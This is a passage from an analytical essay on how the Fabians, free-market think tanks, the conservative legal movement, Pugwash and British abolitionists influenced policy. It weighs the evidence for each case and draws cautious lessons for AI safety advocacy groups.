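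According to the same essay, the Old Age Pensions Act of 1908 and the National Insurance Act of 1911, both Liberal reforms, "echoed Fabian proposals". Such a resemblance is weak evidence of influence when several people are proposing similar things. Pease recalls that in April 1883, before the Society existed, a writer in a British review was alarmed by the German chancellor Bismarck's plan to pay pensions to workmen who could no longer work. British politicians could therefore have heard of the idea without the Fabians, though Fabian tracts may have made it more respectable in Britain.

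Crediting the Fabians with national insurance is even harder to justify, because the Society opposed the National Insurance Bill, as Pease's history records. The Fabians may still have influenced how people thought about poverty in general.

The best claim for Fabian influence concerns Labour's 1918 constitution. Sidney Webb took a leading part in drafting it, and it committed the party to common ownership of the means of production. Even a sceptical account is consistent with this claim. In *Right Book Club*, Ross (1966) reviews the historian A. M. McBriar's *Fabian Socialism and English Politics*, which covers 1884 to 1918, and concludes that the Fabians began to influence Labour's detailed policies only at the end of that period.

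Although Webb drafted the text, Labour might well have adopted a similar aim in different words without him. The Trades Union Congress, the unions' national body, had already endorsed public ownership of the means of production in 1893. Webb probably contributed more to the details of the programme, which fewer people could have written.

Shaw boasted in 1947 that the Labour government was "crammed with ex-Fabians", including the prime minister, Clement Attlee. Every Labour prime minister up to Gordon Brown belonged to the Society, according to Courtemanche. But ambitious Labour politicians had reasons to join whether or not it taught them anything.

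Under the Poor Law, local authorities gave relief to the destitute on terms harsh enough to deter them from asking. Beatrice Webb sat on a royal commission that examined the law, and in 1909 she and a few other members issued a Minority Report calling for it to be abolished. Pease traces many of the report's leading ideas to a Fabian paper on unemployment from 1886, so the Society had worked on the problem for more than twenty years. In 1910–11 Webb formed the National Committee for the Prevention of Destitution, built around the Fabian Society, to force the government to adopt the report's plan.

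Cole wrote that the committee "failed," and Parliament did not finally end the Poor Law until 1948. The report may have prepared opinion for that later change, but the same argument could turn almost any defeat into a delayed victory. The committee's failure shows that years of research, an official platform and a public campaign were not enough when ministers had other plans. It does not show that quiet advice would have done better, and Cole treats the committee as a pressure group rather than an example of permeation proper.

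### The historians' dispute

Insiders wrote the first histories of the Society. Pease had been its secretary, and Webb and Shaw revised his manuscript, yet his book is fairly modest about the Society's competence. Cole gave the Society more credit. She wrote that most people blamed poverty on the character of the poor when the Fabians started, and that hardly anyone did by her time. She attributed this change "in great part" to the Fabians' persistent propaganda.

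Cole's explanation of why opinion changed leaves out too much. Beatrice Webb herself thought that British socialism came from a wider unease among educated and wealthy people about how many of their compatriots were poor. According to Courtemanche, the philanthropist Charles Booth set out to disprove a socialist claim that 25 per cent of Londoners lived in poverty, but found that the figure was closer to 35 per cent. Booth's work, which the Fabians used but did not commission, may have persuaded people whom socialist tracts could not, because he had expected the opposite result.

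Most early historians accepted the Fabians' account of themselves as the main group that gave socialism a foothold in Britain and prepared the way for the Labour Party. From the middle of the twentieth century, Eric Hobsbawm, McBriar and others rejected it, arguing that Labour grew out of the trade unions and the Independent Labour Party (ILP), a socialist party founded in 1893. They said the ILP took its strategy from Marxists in the labour movement such as H. H. Champion, while the Fabians were busy with Liberal politicians and ignored or even opposed the organisations that mattered.

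Ross, writing in a Marxist journal, says McBriar "explodes the myth" that the Society deserves credit for forming the Labour Party, and shows that its attempts to gain influence through permeation were a "notable failure". But Ross thinks McBriar overlooked the Fabians' success in establishing their belief in gradual, constitutional change deep within the labour movement. He says the politics and economics of the time explain why the belief took hold. Such a belief could matter more than any single act, but it is much harder to trace to one group, since many trade unionists had practical reasons to prefer elections to revolution.

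Bevir thinks both sides are partly right, but that both wrongly treat the Fabians as a single body with a single strategy. Fabians varied in their support for the ILP. Webb kept his distance, while Shaw attended the founding conference in Bradford and was delighted with it. Keir Hardie, who chaired that conference, had joined the Society, and two Fabians founded the Manchester branch. In February 1892, delegates from 15 local Fabian societies had voted to welcome an independent labour party.

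The evidence fits Bevir's account better than either of the older ones. His account also makes the Society's influence harder to measure, because that influence depends on who counts as a Fabian. If Hardie does, Fabians helped to found the ILP. But Hardie was mainly a labour organiser who had joined the Society, and there is little reason to think he would have stayed out of politics without it. Webb argued against the new party, so his version of permeation, which modern admirers usually have in mind, deserves the least credit for it.

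### The Fabians as a model for effective altruists

Effective altruists have taken an interest in the Fabians since at least 2018. Alexander came to the subject after reading about the twentieth-century free-market movement, and expected disciplined strategists. In Pease's history he found people who forgot to raise money and left for other interests. Besant, for example, joined a new religious movement and moved to India. Alexander still draws some practical lessons from the Fabians. They made socialism look respectable, even in their choice of stationery. They encouraged promising members to stand for school boards and local councils, and left mass agitation to working-class groups, which were better at it. Alexander acknowledges that the Society's importance is open to debate and that it may have "picked a winning horse".

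*The Fabian society was weirdly similar to the EA movement* (2022), a short post prompted by Alexander's review, mainly lists resemblances between the two movements. Both attracted clever, rather eccentric people, and critics dismissed both as talking clubs for the privileged. Little of the resemblance seems to come from imitation. *How To Increase The Impact Of The EA Community (II)* reports that Toby Ord, one of the founders of effective altruism, said the Fabians had not explicitly inspired them.

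That essay is the most ambitious of the three. It attributes the Fabians' success to talented people, evidence-based research and skill in spreading ideas, and recommends that effective altruists practise permeation by building long-term contacts with governments. A commenter objected that listing the Society's goals and noting how many came about does not show that the Fabians caused them. The commenter also thought the essay's other evidence, the Society's famous members and Cole's praise, was weak, since many influential people had endorsed PlayPumps, a charity whose water pumps turned out to be ineffective.

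The essay's author replied that the aim had been to draw lessons, and that a rigorous causal analysis would need far more space. The author conceded that the essay should have put more emphasis on three specific routes of influence: the drafting of Labour's constitution, the Education Act of 1902 and the LSE.

These claims are better evidence than a list of goals, although the one about education is much weaker than the other two. The commenter's objection applies to the essay's lessons as much as to its history. If most of these reforms would have happened without the Fabians, their research and contacts with politicians may not have been what worked, and copying them would be a mistake.

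## Free-market think tanks and the conservative legal movement

Friedrich Hayek, who joined the Fabians' London School of Economics in 1931, thought free-market economists should learn from the Fabians. In his first lecture there, he said very few non-socialists were left. But he noted that the thinkers behind the new orthodoxy, including the Fabians, had been marginal only a few years earlier, and he hoped his side could recover in the same way if it was patient. *Mountain Views*, a review in The Nation of historian Angus Burgin's book about Hayek's circle, *The Great Persuasion*, recounts the lecture.

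Over the next fifty years Hayek's allies built a network of economists and think tanks whose ideas reached the governments of Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan. American conservatives later built a comparable network in law. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, covers both movements. Open Philanthropy funds AI safety work, and Muehlhauser chose cases partly because they resembled the young field of AI risk research. Governments and courts adopted much of what the two movements wanted while many of the founders were still alive. But both movements had rich allies, and the free-market economists also benefited from an economic crisis they had not caused.

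### Hayek's theory of intellectuals

Hayek called himself a liberal in the older sense, meaning someone who wants free markets and limited government. In his 1949 essay *The Intellectuals and Socialism*, he argued that socialism never began as a working-class movement. In his account, theorists invented it, intellectuals adopted it, and workers accepted it as their programme only after long persuasion.

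Hayek used "intellectuals" to mean "secondhand dealers in ideas" rather than scholars. He included journalists, teachers, ministers, novelists and cartoonists, as well as scientists and doctors when they talk about subjects other than their own. Intellectuals in this sense need to be able to talk about many subjects and to hear of new ideas before their audience does, but they need not be clever or know anything in particular. Because they can't judge most ideas on the details, they prefer those that fit their general picture of the world. They pass on the facts and arguments that suit this picture, mostly in good faith, and their employers can do little about it. Hayek's examples include newspapers whose staff moved readers towards socialism even though the owners were capitalists. Even experts depend on these intermediaries for whatever lies outside their own field. Hayek thought that once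 the more active intellectuals believe something, its general acceptance is almost automatic.

Hayek's account is less encouraging for experts than Haas's theory, in which agreement among experts matters a lot. Hayek claimed that most economists had always opposed socialism, but that this had made little difference because intellectuals had adopted the views of a minority.

Hayek therefore advised liberals to offer a "liberal Utopia", since intellectuals enjoy general ideas and find technical improvements dull. He thought liberals should leave compromise to politicians and be wary of close ties to government and business. An economist whom the government consults has to sound practical, which discourages the long-range speculation that would win over intellectuals. If he accepts help from businessmen, he loses credibility with the intellectuals he needs to spread his ideas. AI safety think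 tanks that advise officials are in much the same position.

Hayek's main evidence is that socialist ideas were popular among intellectuals in Germany, England and France before they shaped policy there. But industrial poverty or war could have moved both intellectuals and voters toward socialism, with the intellectuals noticing the problems sooner. Hayek also set no limit on how long ideas should take to influence policy, so no period of failure would count against his theory.

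### From Mont Pelerin to Thatcher and Reagan

In 1947 Hayek brought just under 40 people, most of them economists, to a resort at Mont Pelerin in Switzerland. They formed the Mont Pelerin Society, which promised not to conduct propaganda or align with any party. Historians usually call its members neoliberals, a word that dates from a 1938 meeting in Paris. Members wanted the state to protect and maintain markets, and many rejected nineteenth-century laissez-faire.

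The Volker Fund, a small foundation started by a Kansas City furniture manufacturer, helped pay for the Society. By the late 1940s it was spending about $1 million a year on free-market projects (well over $10 million in today's money). It also contributed to Hayek's salary at the University of Chicago for ten years, so his supporters could get him a university post without waiting for universities to accept his views.

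The Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA) was the first think tank to follow Hayek's theory closely. Vaughan (2016), in *What the EA community can learn from the rise of the neoliberals*, tells the usual story of its origins. Antony Fisher had read a condensed version of *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek's 1944 warning that economic planning leads to tyranny, and asked Hayek whether he should enter politics. Hayek told him to reach teachers and writers instead, because politicians would follow them. Fisher founded the institute in London in 1955 and funded it from his chicken business. Its staff applied existing free-market economics to current problems rather than developing new theories, and published the results for teachers and writers to read.

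By 1987 the IEA had produced more than 300 publications. It had 250 corporate supporters and a budget of about £1.6 million in 2016 money, perhaps twenty times what PauseAI UK spends now. Fisher also set up the Atlas foundation, which helped start 36 similar institutes in 18 countries.

The last link, from think tanks to governments, is the hardest to establish. Vaughan repeats a well-known anecdote in which Thatcher banged Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty* on a table and told her colleagues that this was what they believed. He also quotes a boast from the Atlas Network that without Fisher there would have been no IEA, without the IEA no Thatcher and quite possibly no Reagan, and so on down to the economic collapse of the Soviet Union. Each step would need its own evidence. *Marketing Marketization*, a survey of research on the Mont Pelerin network, provides firmer evidence that the Thatcher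 and Reagan governments both employed members of the Society as key staff. This establishes access and makes influence on particular policies likely, but Thatcher may have hired these people because she already agreed with them.

The same survey describes a better documented case, the campaign for floating exchange rates. Under the Bretton Woods system of 1944, governments kept exchange rates fixed and restricted flows of capital, and the United States promised to exchange dollars for gold. The Society's members disliked this system but disagreed about what should replace it. Hayek and Ludwig von Mises wanted a gold standard, while Milton Friedman and others wanted exchange rates to float. Friedman's side prevailed within the Society, and in the 1960s it made the case for floating rates to economists, central bankers and private bankers through publications and an influential series of conferences.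 Some of these advocates then became advisers to President Nixon, who ended the dollar's link to gold in 1971.

Most experts had expected floating exchange rates to cause instability, so the campaigners probably did change minds. They won by persuading specialists and taking advisory posts, with little need for journalists or teachers, which fits Haas's theory better than Hayek's. Bretton Woods was also close to collapse because the United States had a growing balance-of-payments problem, so the advisers may have had more effect on what replaced the system than on whether it survived. *Marketing Marketization* is cautious about claims of influence and says that in-depth research on the question "has only just begun".

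### The economic crisis and business money

Between 1973 and 1982, inflation and unemployment both rose in Britain and the United States. Under the Keynesian theory most governments relied on, this was not supposed to happen. Friedman said the role of thinkers was to keep alternatives available until events made change inevitable. In Kingdon's terms, the neoliberals had a proposal ready when the policy window opened.

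Some of the change would probably have happened without the think tanks. In August 1979 Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, appointed Paul Volcker to run the Federal Reserve. Volcker restricted the money supply, and inflation fell from 14.8 per cent in March 1980 to below 3 per cent in 1983. Almost any government would have tried to bring down inflation that high. But governments could have done so without privatising state companies or deregulating banking, so a ready-made programme probably mattered more for those policies. Electoral luck mattered too. Vaughan cites the historian Daniel Stedman Jones, who argues that Labour might have benefited from the recession of the early 1980s if it had chosen the moderate Denis Healey as leader, or if the Falklands War had not happened.

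Muehlhauser suspects that business was the most important factor. Large companies and wealthy people stood to benefit most from neoliberal policies, and they were best able to pay for spreading the ideas. As early as 1945, companies ordered many of the million reprints of the condensed *Road to Serfdom* and gave them to employees. Olson's theory predicts this kind of support, since a few large firms had a lot to gain.

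Business money explains the timing poorly. American businessmen opposed Roosevelt's New Deal from the 1930s and promoted Hayek in the 1940s, but policy moved toward their views only after the crisis. Money helps explain how the network survived thirty years with few results, and it may also explain which version of neoliberalism won. Henry Simons, an early Chicago economist, called monopoly the "great enemy of democracy", and the Society's co-founder Wilhelm Röpke wanted the state to support artisans and traditional farming. Later Chicago economists thought monopolies were relatively harmless and worried more about trade unions, which suited corporate donors much better. Nobody has shown that donors caused this shift, but a movement that depends on donors should expect some pressure to adopt views that suit them.

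The crisis, then, best explains when policy changed, and the network helps to explain what governments adopted. Business support kept the network going until the crisis came. AI safety organisations could prepare for a crisis in the same way, but would have more trouble finding business support, because many of their proposals would impose costs on some of the world's richest companies. Muehlhauser makes the general point that the neoliberals' methods may not work as well for a cause without a wealthy constituency.

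### Vaughan's lessons for effective altruists

Vaughan wrote his essay for effective altruists, who he thought focused too much on money, recruits and attention. He took three main lessons from the neoliberals: seek academic influence, describe an inspiring future, and pay for talented people to develop their ideas. He thought the neoliberals were unusual because they planned their success, whereas many movements form in response to events.

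The essay includes some sensible warnings. Vaughan says successful movements tend to rewrite their history, and that business may have co-opted this one. He also suggests that a utopian faith in markets made it harder for neoliberals to notice contrary evidence before the 2008 financial crisis, and says their support for General Pinochet's dictatorship in Chile badly damaged their reputation.

Even so, he took most of the strategic lessons from the neoliberals' own writings, especially the IEA book *Waging the War of Ideas*. Some of the history is also wrong. He implies that a coup preceded Salvador Allende's government in Chile, but Allende won an election. He also says the Fabian Society founded the Labour Party, which greatly exaggerates its role.

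Burgin's history, as *The Nation* describes it, challenges the idea of a plan more directly. The early members of the Mont Pelerin Society were full of doubt and could not agree on a name for their beliefs or on how much to criticise capitalism. Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* accepted limits on working hours, state help with health insurance and a guaranteed minimum of food and shelter. *Reader's Digest* cut passages on how a minimum wage might be compatible with competition but kept the polemics, and Hayek was frustrated by how Americans then read him. By the early 1960s the Society had nearly broken up, and Röpke had left. Friedman, who became its president in 1970, thought it should close.

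Friedman's career is evidence against Hayek's advice to keep out of politics. He advised Barry Goldwater's presidential campaign in 1964, wrote a column in *Newsweek* and made a television series. He may have been able to do this because others had spent twenty years making the ideas respectable. If so, a movement needs both intellectual and political work, but the history does not show how much of each.

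The reviewer also objects that Burgin makes the founders seem more isolated than they were. They had support from parts of business and the political class throughout, and accepted it despite their qualms. This makes their rise look less like the triumph of an isolated group, the part of the story that small groups usually find inspiring.

### Why conservative lawyers needed their own institutions

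The two movements were directly connected. Hayek arranged for the Volker Fund to help bring Aaron Director to Chicago, where Director helped found law and economics, the use of economic theory to analyse legal rules.

The conservative legal movement as a whole started from a different problem. Republicans won five of the six presidential elections from 1968 to 1988, but for much of that time they made little headway in the law. Teles explains why in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008). American liberals (people on the centre-left) had built a system of agencies, courts and programmes that made expertise and professional contacts more important and elections less so. The Ford Foundation had also given large sums to legal clinics and public-interest law firms, which bring cases to change policy. A new president could not quickly replace all the people who brought these cases,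 taught law students or advised judges.

According to Somin (2009), in *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, Teles's most important finding is that legal change needs both demand from voters or interest groups and a supply of trained advocates, law firms and willing judges, which demand does not produce by itself. For AI policy, this would mean that a public majority for regulation achieves little if nobody can draft the rules or staff the agency that enforces them.

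Conservatives first tried to copy the liberals' law firms. In 1973 lawyers from Reagan's administration in California founded the Pacific Legal Foundation to defend the state government against lawsuits from the left, and business leaders helped fund it. Similar firms followed in other regions. According to Teles, most of this first generation failed. The firms mainly reacted to liberal cases, and they relied on local businessmen who dropped their free-market principles when they profited from government intervention. When the Mountain States Legal Foundation challenged government-created monopolies, its most important funder, Joe Coors, quit the board.

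Pacific Legal did better after changing course. Decker's *Political Investment, the Grassroots, and Policy Change* describes how, within a year, it began suing government agencies on behalf of property owners. In 1987 it won a Supreme Court case against the California Coastal Commission, which had demanded public access to beaches in return for building permits. But Pacific Legal never turned ordinary Californians against the commission, and in the 1990s a Republican governor signed a bill giving the commission more power.

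In 1980 the activist Michael Horowitz criticised almost all of this work in a report for the Scaife Foundation, a conservative funder. He said the movement should depend less on business, organise by issue instead of region, move closer to Washington, compete for young lawyers in universities and make a moral case that would attract them. Several foundations redirected their funding accordingly. Newer firms, such as the Institute for Justice, chose cases on principle and brought more important ones before the Supreme Court than their predecessors had.

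### The Federalist Society and the judges' course

Conservative and libertarian students at Yale, Harvard and Chicago founded the Federalist Society in 1982. It organised debates and talks where members got to know one another. Heilbrunn (2010), in a review of Teles's book, reports that the Reagan administration and its judges hired the Society's entire founding group. Under George W. Bush, officials used membership as a sign of commitment. One of them told Teles that membership was informative because joining carried risks at such liberal law schools. The officials also checked whether candidates went to the monthly lunches.

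Teles thinks such networks were a by-product of events that people attended out of intellectual interest. If he is right, a fellowship that exists mainly to place people in government might attract fewer good candidates than one that offers serious debate. But the students who joined soon learned that membership could also help their careers, and it is hard to separate the two motives.

Henry Manne, a law professor, did the most to spread law and economics. He ran courses of several weeks for law professors and, from 1976, for federal judges. *Response* (Teles, 2009), a reply to reviewers of Teles's book, argues that these courses worked mainly by making law and economics respectable, and only in small part by persuasion. Many lawyers had thought the field disreputable, and they could not easily go on thinking so once federal judges were studying it.

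The judges' course also provides the best evidence of influence in either movement. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) reports that the course trained almost half of all federal judges between 1976 and 1999. The paper compares each judge's rulings before and after attending, and finds that afterwards judges used more economic language, decided economic cases more conservatively and ruled against regulatory agencies more often. They also favoured weaker antitrust enforcement and imposed more and longer criminal sentences.

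Judges who were already becoming more conservative might have chosen to attend, which would produce the same pattern. This is less of a worry than usual, because judges of all backgrounds applied, the course was often full and places went to whoever applied first. The result is good evidence that teaching officials can change what they do, and the effect on sentencing suggests that it can change decisions well beyond the subject taught. But the course lasted weeks, whereas AI safety groups usually give short briefings, and judges have more freedom than legislators to act on what they learn.

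### What the funders bought

The sums were modest by the standards of American philanthropy. According to Muehlhauser, the John M. Olin Foundation and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million to law and economics from 1985 to 1989. Militarist Monitor's *John M. Olin Foundation* puts Olin's grants to university law and economics programmes at $13 million between 1987 and 1993, or roughly $2 million a year. *Long Before McCutcheon*, an interview on the movement's history, puts the total for the whole conservative response in law at "tens of millions of dollars".

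The Washington Examiner's *Money at Work* compares Olin with the Ford Foundation, which spent nearly $300 million on "social-justice grantmaking" in 2002 alone. Olin's grants since the mid-1970s totaled not much more than that. The reviewer concludes that Olin had more influence per dollar. This may well be true, but the comparison favors Olin because Ford's grants covered many causes. Teles also rejects the idea that conservatives won by outspending liberals. Among the 100 largest American foundations by assets, he found only one, ranked 83rd, that actively supported conservative policy and academic work. However, his count leaves out companies and individual donors, which were important to the movement.

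Teles attributes the funders' success to what he calls spread betting. They backed many projects, gave the people running them a lot of freedom, and then put more money into whatever worked. Levine, in *Steve Teles' The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*, points out that some of the ideas they backed conflicted. They funded law and economics, religious conservatism and the view that judges should follow the original intent of the Constitution's authors.

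Liberals who later tried to imitate the movement often missed this. They believed in what Teles calls the "myth of diabolical competence", the idea that conservatives had followed a detailed plan with unlimited money. Many traced this plan to a 1971 memorandum by the lawyer Lewis Powell, who urged businesses to defend themselves in court. Teles says the memorandum was not a blueprint for much of anything and that the approach it recommended failed.

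His case for spread betting has weaknesses. Few people write books about funders who spread their bets and lost, so the success of one such group does not show that the method usually works. The foundations also did some planning, since they changed direction after reading Horowitz's report, which was a strategy for the whole movement. *What Consequences Do Ideas Have*, another review of the book, connects the movement's rise to the decay of the New Deal political order and to Reagan's presidency. Without a president who wanted conservative lawyers, the Society's members would have had far fewer jobs open to them. Somin adds that Teles says little about social conservatives, so it is unclear whether the book's conclusions apply even to the rest of the American right.

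### How long such influence lasts

Teles acknowledges that conservatives changed little in areas where public programmes had large constituencies, such as Social Security. They also changed little on property rights. In *Kelo v. New London* (2005), the Institute for Justice asked the Supreme Court to stop a city from taking people's homes for private development. It lost, but the case made most Americans aware of the practice, and a majority of state legislatures took the matter up. Teles quotes Somin, who says almost all the laws that followed were useless because property developers and local governments were much better organised than the people who objected.

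The Federalist Society's influence on judges seemed more secure. Nonprofit Quarterly's *The Patience of Conservative Philanthropy and Our Federal Court System* credits it with producing Donald Trump's Supreme Court short list. ProPublica describes how Leonard Leo, one of the Society's longtime leaders, placed its members in judgeships, the White House and other government posts. Trump appointed three justices in his first term, giving conservatives a six-to-three majority.

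The relationship broke down in May 2025, after a federal trade court ruled against Trump's tariffs. On Truth Social, he blamed the Society for "bad advice" on judges and called Leo a "sleazebag". In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the emergency-powers law he had relied on did not authorise the tariffs. Two of his appointees, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, were in the majority, and Trump attacked them for it.

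The Federalist Society's judicial appointments therefore outlasted its access to Trump. Federal judges serve for life, so Trump could stop taking the Society's advice but could not remove the judges he had already appointed on that advice. AI safety groups that place former fellows in government lack this protection, because a new administration can dismiss most political appointees and staff. Life tenure also does not guarantee control over how a judge rules. Trump's three Supreme Court appointees split over the tariffs, with Brett Kavanaugh dissenting.

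The tariffs are also a setback for Hayek's side. He thought free trade was one of the ideals that could still stir people's imaginations, and for decades Republican leaders mostly supported it. One president turned much of the party against it within a few years, while the think tanks that had argued for it were still operating.

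## Scientists, abolitionists and what historical cases can show

The free-market economists and the conservative lawyers mainly tried to influence educated opinion in their own countries, and both took decades. Two other campaigns used different methods. From 1957, a few hundred scientists tried to influence two hostile governments at once, one of them a dictatorship, and may have had results within six years. From 1787, British opponents of the slave trade combined allies in Parliament with petitions and a boycott that drew in hundreds of thousands of people.

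### Scientists across the Iron Curtain

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement in London on behalf of Albert Einstein and other leading scientists. It warned that the hydrogen bomb endangered humanity and called on scientists to meet. Two years later 22 scientists, four of them from the Soviet Union, met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The businessman Cyrus Eaton had offered to pay for the meeting if they held it there, because he had a country lodge nearby.

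*The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes an openly elitist organisation. A small committee decided whom to invite, often on a personal recommendation, and about 430 scientists had attended by 1967. They talked off the record and were supposed to speak for themselves, not their countries. Afterwards they could quietly pass on what they had heard to officials they knew. Specialists call this Track II diplomacy: unofficial talks between people who have no power to negotiate but may influence those who do.

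Western officials often regarded their own countries' participants as unreliable, while the Soviet state picked scientists it trusted, briefed them before each conference and questioned them afterwards. Soviet scientists were therefore less free to speak, but what they heard was more likely to reach the leadership. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength".

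This work cost very little. The American group thought it needed $50,000 for 1963 (about $410,000 in 2019 money), and in most years it had to manage on roughly half that (Karnofsky 2019, *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*). Eaton became a liability after he befriended the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, and the scientists struggled to replace his money after they gave it up.

### The test ban of 1963

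The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited all nuclear tests except those underground. Rethinking Security (2025) repeats the usual view that Pugwash helped lay the foundations for this treaty and several others. Karnofsky, summarising a review by the historian Paul Rubinson, reports that people closely involved in the negotiations credited the Pugwash conferences directly. Their testimony is some evidence of influence, though retired negotiators have little reason to withhold credit from well-meaning scientists.

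The "black box" scheme offers more specific evidence. Governments could not agree to ban all tests, partly because the Soviet Union didn't want foreign inspectors on its territory looking for underground explosions. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested using sealed, automatic seismic stations instead. By December the Soviet government was proposing three of them. A minister told the British Parliament that such stations would help but could not identify every event, so some on-site inspection would still be necessary (Hansard, 1962). At about the same time, Pugwash's secretary-general, Joseph Rotblat, wrote to the *New York Times* to dispute Henry Kissinger's comments on the scheme, according to the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 117635*.

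An idea from a Pugwash meeting thus reached official negotiations in about three months, though Soviet delegates came with instructions and may have brought it from Moscow. The idea was Pugwash's most traceable contribution, but it was a contribution to a broader ban that failed. It didn't produce the treaty, because the governments settled the argument over underground tests by leaving them out and so no longer needed the boxes.

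There were plenty of other reasons for a partial ban. In an oral history from ADST (2016), an association of diplomats, the American negotiator Akalovsky recalls that by 1958 there was pressure to stop at least atmospheric tests, with big demonstrations in England. That March the Soviet Union stopped testing on its own, which embarrassed the US government, and the governments then held an official conference of experts on detection, as the National Security Archive recounts. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev had an obvious motive to reach an agreement, and the journalist Norman Cousins carried messages between them. Pugwash may have helped, but it's hard to argue that the treaty depended on it.

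### The missile defence treaty of 1972

Anti-ballistic missiles destroy incoming nuclear missiles. In the 1960s American scientists came to believe that these defences would make both the United States and the Soviet Union less safe. The cheapest way to counter them is to build more warheads, which speeds up the arms race. In a crisis, each side would also have a reason to strike first, because its defences would then only have to stop a weakened retaliation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed each country two defensive sites, too few to protect its whole territory.

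In a 2022 case study for effective altruists, Rani drew mainly on Evangelista's research to check whether Pugwash persuaded the Soviet government of this view. She found strong evidence that American scientists persuaded Soviet ones. Two Americans who met the head of the Soviet delegation before and after further informal meetings said he was deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year. Soviet scientists could also read the American arguments in journals, but those articles were about American interests. At the meetings, people they had come to trust could explain why limits would also benefit the Soviet Union.

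It is much less clear that the Soviet scientists then persuaded their leaders. They had the connections, and the leadership noticed in 1967 when a scientist and a military official in the Soviet delegation disagreed about missile defence. But hardly any record survives of what the scientists told the leaders. The Soviet government did start using the American scientists' argument, but perhaps only because it was a convenient way to signal that it would negotiate.

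Soviet leaders also wanted an arms agreement for its own sake. They may already have concluded that missile defences would never work, in which case they lost almost nothing by giving them up. Rani thinks this is about as likely as the alternative, that they still had hopes for the technology and the scientists' warnings were crucial. She nevertheless calls the treaty a big win for Track II diplomacy, and one reader objected that this fits poorly with her estimate. Even so, a close to even chance that Pugwash was decisive would be a remarkable return on such small budgets, even though the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

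Rani found no sign that the conferences produced new policy ideas. The Americans arrived with an argument they had already worked out and repeated it to the same people until some accepted it. Kubbig (1998) similarly calls the scientists icebreakers and stresses that the conferences were valuable as a place to communicate, while acknowledging their limits.

Historians may never settle how much Pugwash achieved, because participants preferred to talk in person or by telephone and many government papers remain secret. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, adds that the organisation's private meetings and complicated structure make research difficult. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, think Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion and may also have influenced policy directly. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in a book on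 the organisation, write of its "modest impact on world politics", which seems a fair reading of the evidence.

### Petitions, sugar and Parliament

In May 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to end the British slave trade. They targeted the trade rather than slavery itself because Parliament was more likely to stop merchants from shipping people than to take away what the law treated as planters' property. Thomas Clarkson toured the ports to interview sailors and collect evidence. William Wilberforce, an MP and a friend of the prime minister, presented the case in the House of Commons. Up to this point, the method resembles the one Sidney Webb used for the Fabians a century later.

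Unlike the early Fabians, the committee also had a national network of Quakers and other religious dissenters who could organise locally. About a hundred petitions reached Parliament in 1788, but in April 1791 the Commons rejected abolition by 163 votes to 88. In response, a pamphlet by William Fox urged people to give up sugar from the slave colonies, and Clarkson estimated that 300,000 did. The boycott gave women, who could not vote and seldom signed these petitions, a way to take part. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions with about 390,000 names, and the Commons voted by 230 to 85 to end the slave trade gradually.

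Such a large shift within a year is fairly good evidence that public pressure changed votes. But MPs had backed a weaker measure, because a minister, Henry Dundas, had persuaded them to insert the word "gradually". The House of Lords then let the matter drop. After war with revolutionary France began in 1793, opponents could portray anyone who organised mass petitions as a dangerous radical, and the public campaign faded for more than a decade.

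The inside strategy revived first, in 1806, when a government sympathetic to abolition took office. James Stephen, an abolitionist lawyer, devised a bill to stop British subjects from supplying slaves to foreign colonies. Ministers presented it as a war measure against France, and it passed with little opposition although it ended a large part of the trade. In 1807 the Commons voted 283 to 16 to abolish the rest. Petitions had made abolition a national issue, but sympathetic ministers and careful drafting got the law through, in a year with far less petitioning than 1792.

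Historians disagree about how much resistance the abolitionists had to overcome. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the sugar colonies were already in decline, which made the slave trade easier to give up. Seymour Drescher later argued that they were still prosperous in 1807. If Drescher is right, abolition of the trade is the best of the historical examples of a campaign beating a rich and organised industry. But the campaign had mass support and demanded only an end to the slave trade. Parliament didn't pass an act to abolish slavery in the colonies until 1833, after another wave of petitions and a large rebellion by enslaved people in Jamaica, and it paid the owners £20 million in compensation.

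### The trouble with famous successes

Pugwash and the abolitionists are famous because people believe they succeeded, and this limits what anyone can learn from them. Suppose 200 groups publish research, hold conferences and cultivate officials, and ten of them get what they want. A historian who studies only those ten will find that they all used these methods, but won't be able to tell whether the methods work, because the 190 groups that failed used them too.

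A doctoral student who studies arms control raised this worry about Rani's choice of case. Rani replied that she wanted to know how much the best dialogues can achieve, not what a typical one does. That makes sense if a few big wins account for most of the benefit. But a funder would also need to know how common those wins are, because Pugwash is a strong argument for funding such dialogues if one in ten does as well, but a weak one if only one in a thousand does.

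The existing research focuses heavily on successes. Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy* (2022) lists the case studies that the funder commissioned, most of which concern laws that passed, such as the Affordable Care Act, causes that won, such as marriage equality, or organisations that lasted. In his Open Philanthropy report, Muehlhauser preferred cases with good sources. This is a sensible way to save time, but it tends to exclude groups that failed, because few people write good histories of them.

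Muehlhauser did include two fields that barely grew. One is cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Its advocates had frozen only about 250 people between the 1960s and 2017, when he wrote, and mainstream scientists remained very sceptical. The other is molecular nanotechnology, a proposal for tiny machines that build things atom by atom. Eric Drexler and a few others had promoted it since the mid-1980s, but when the American government began to spend heavily on nanotechnology, officials mostly excluded Drexler and funded more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

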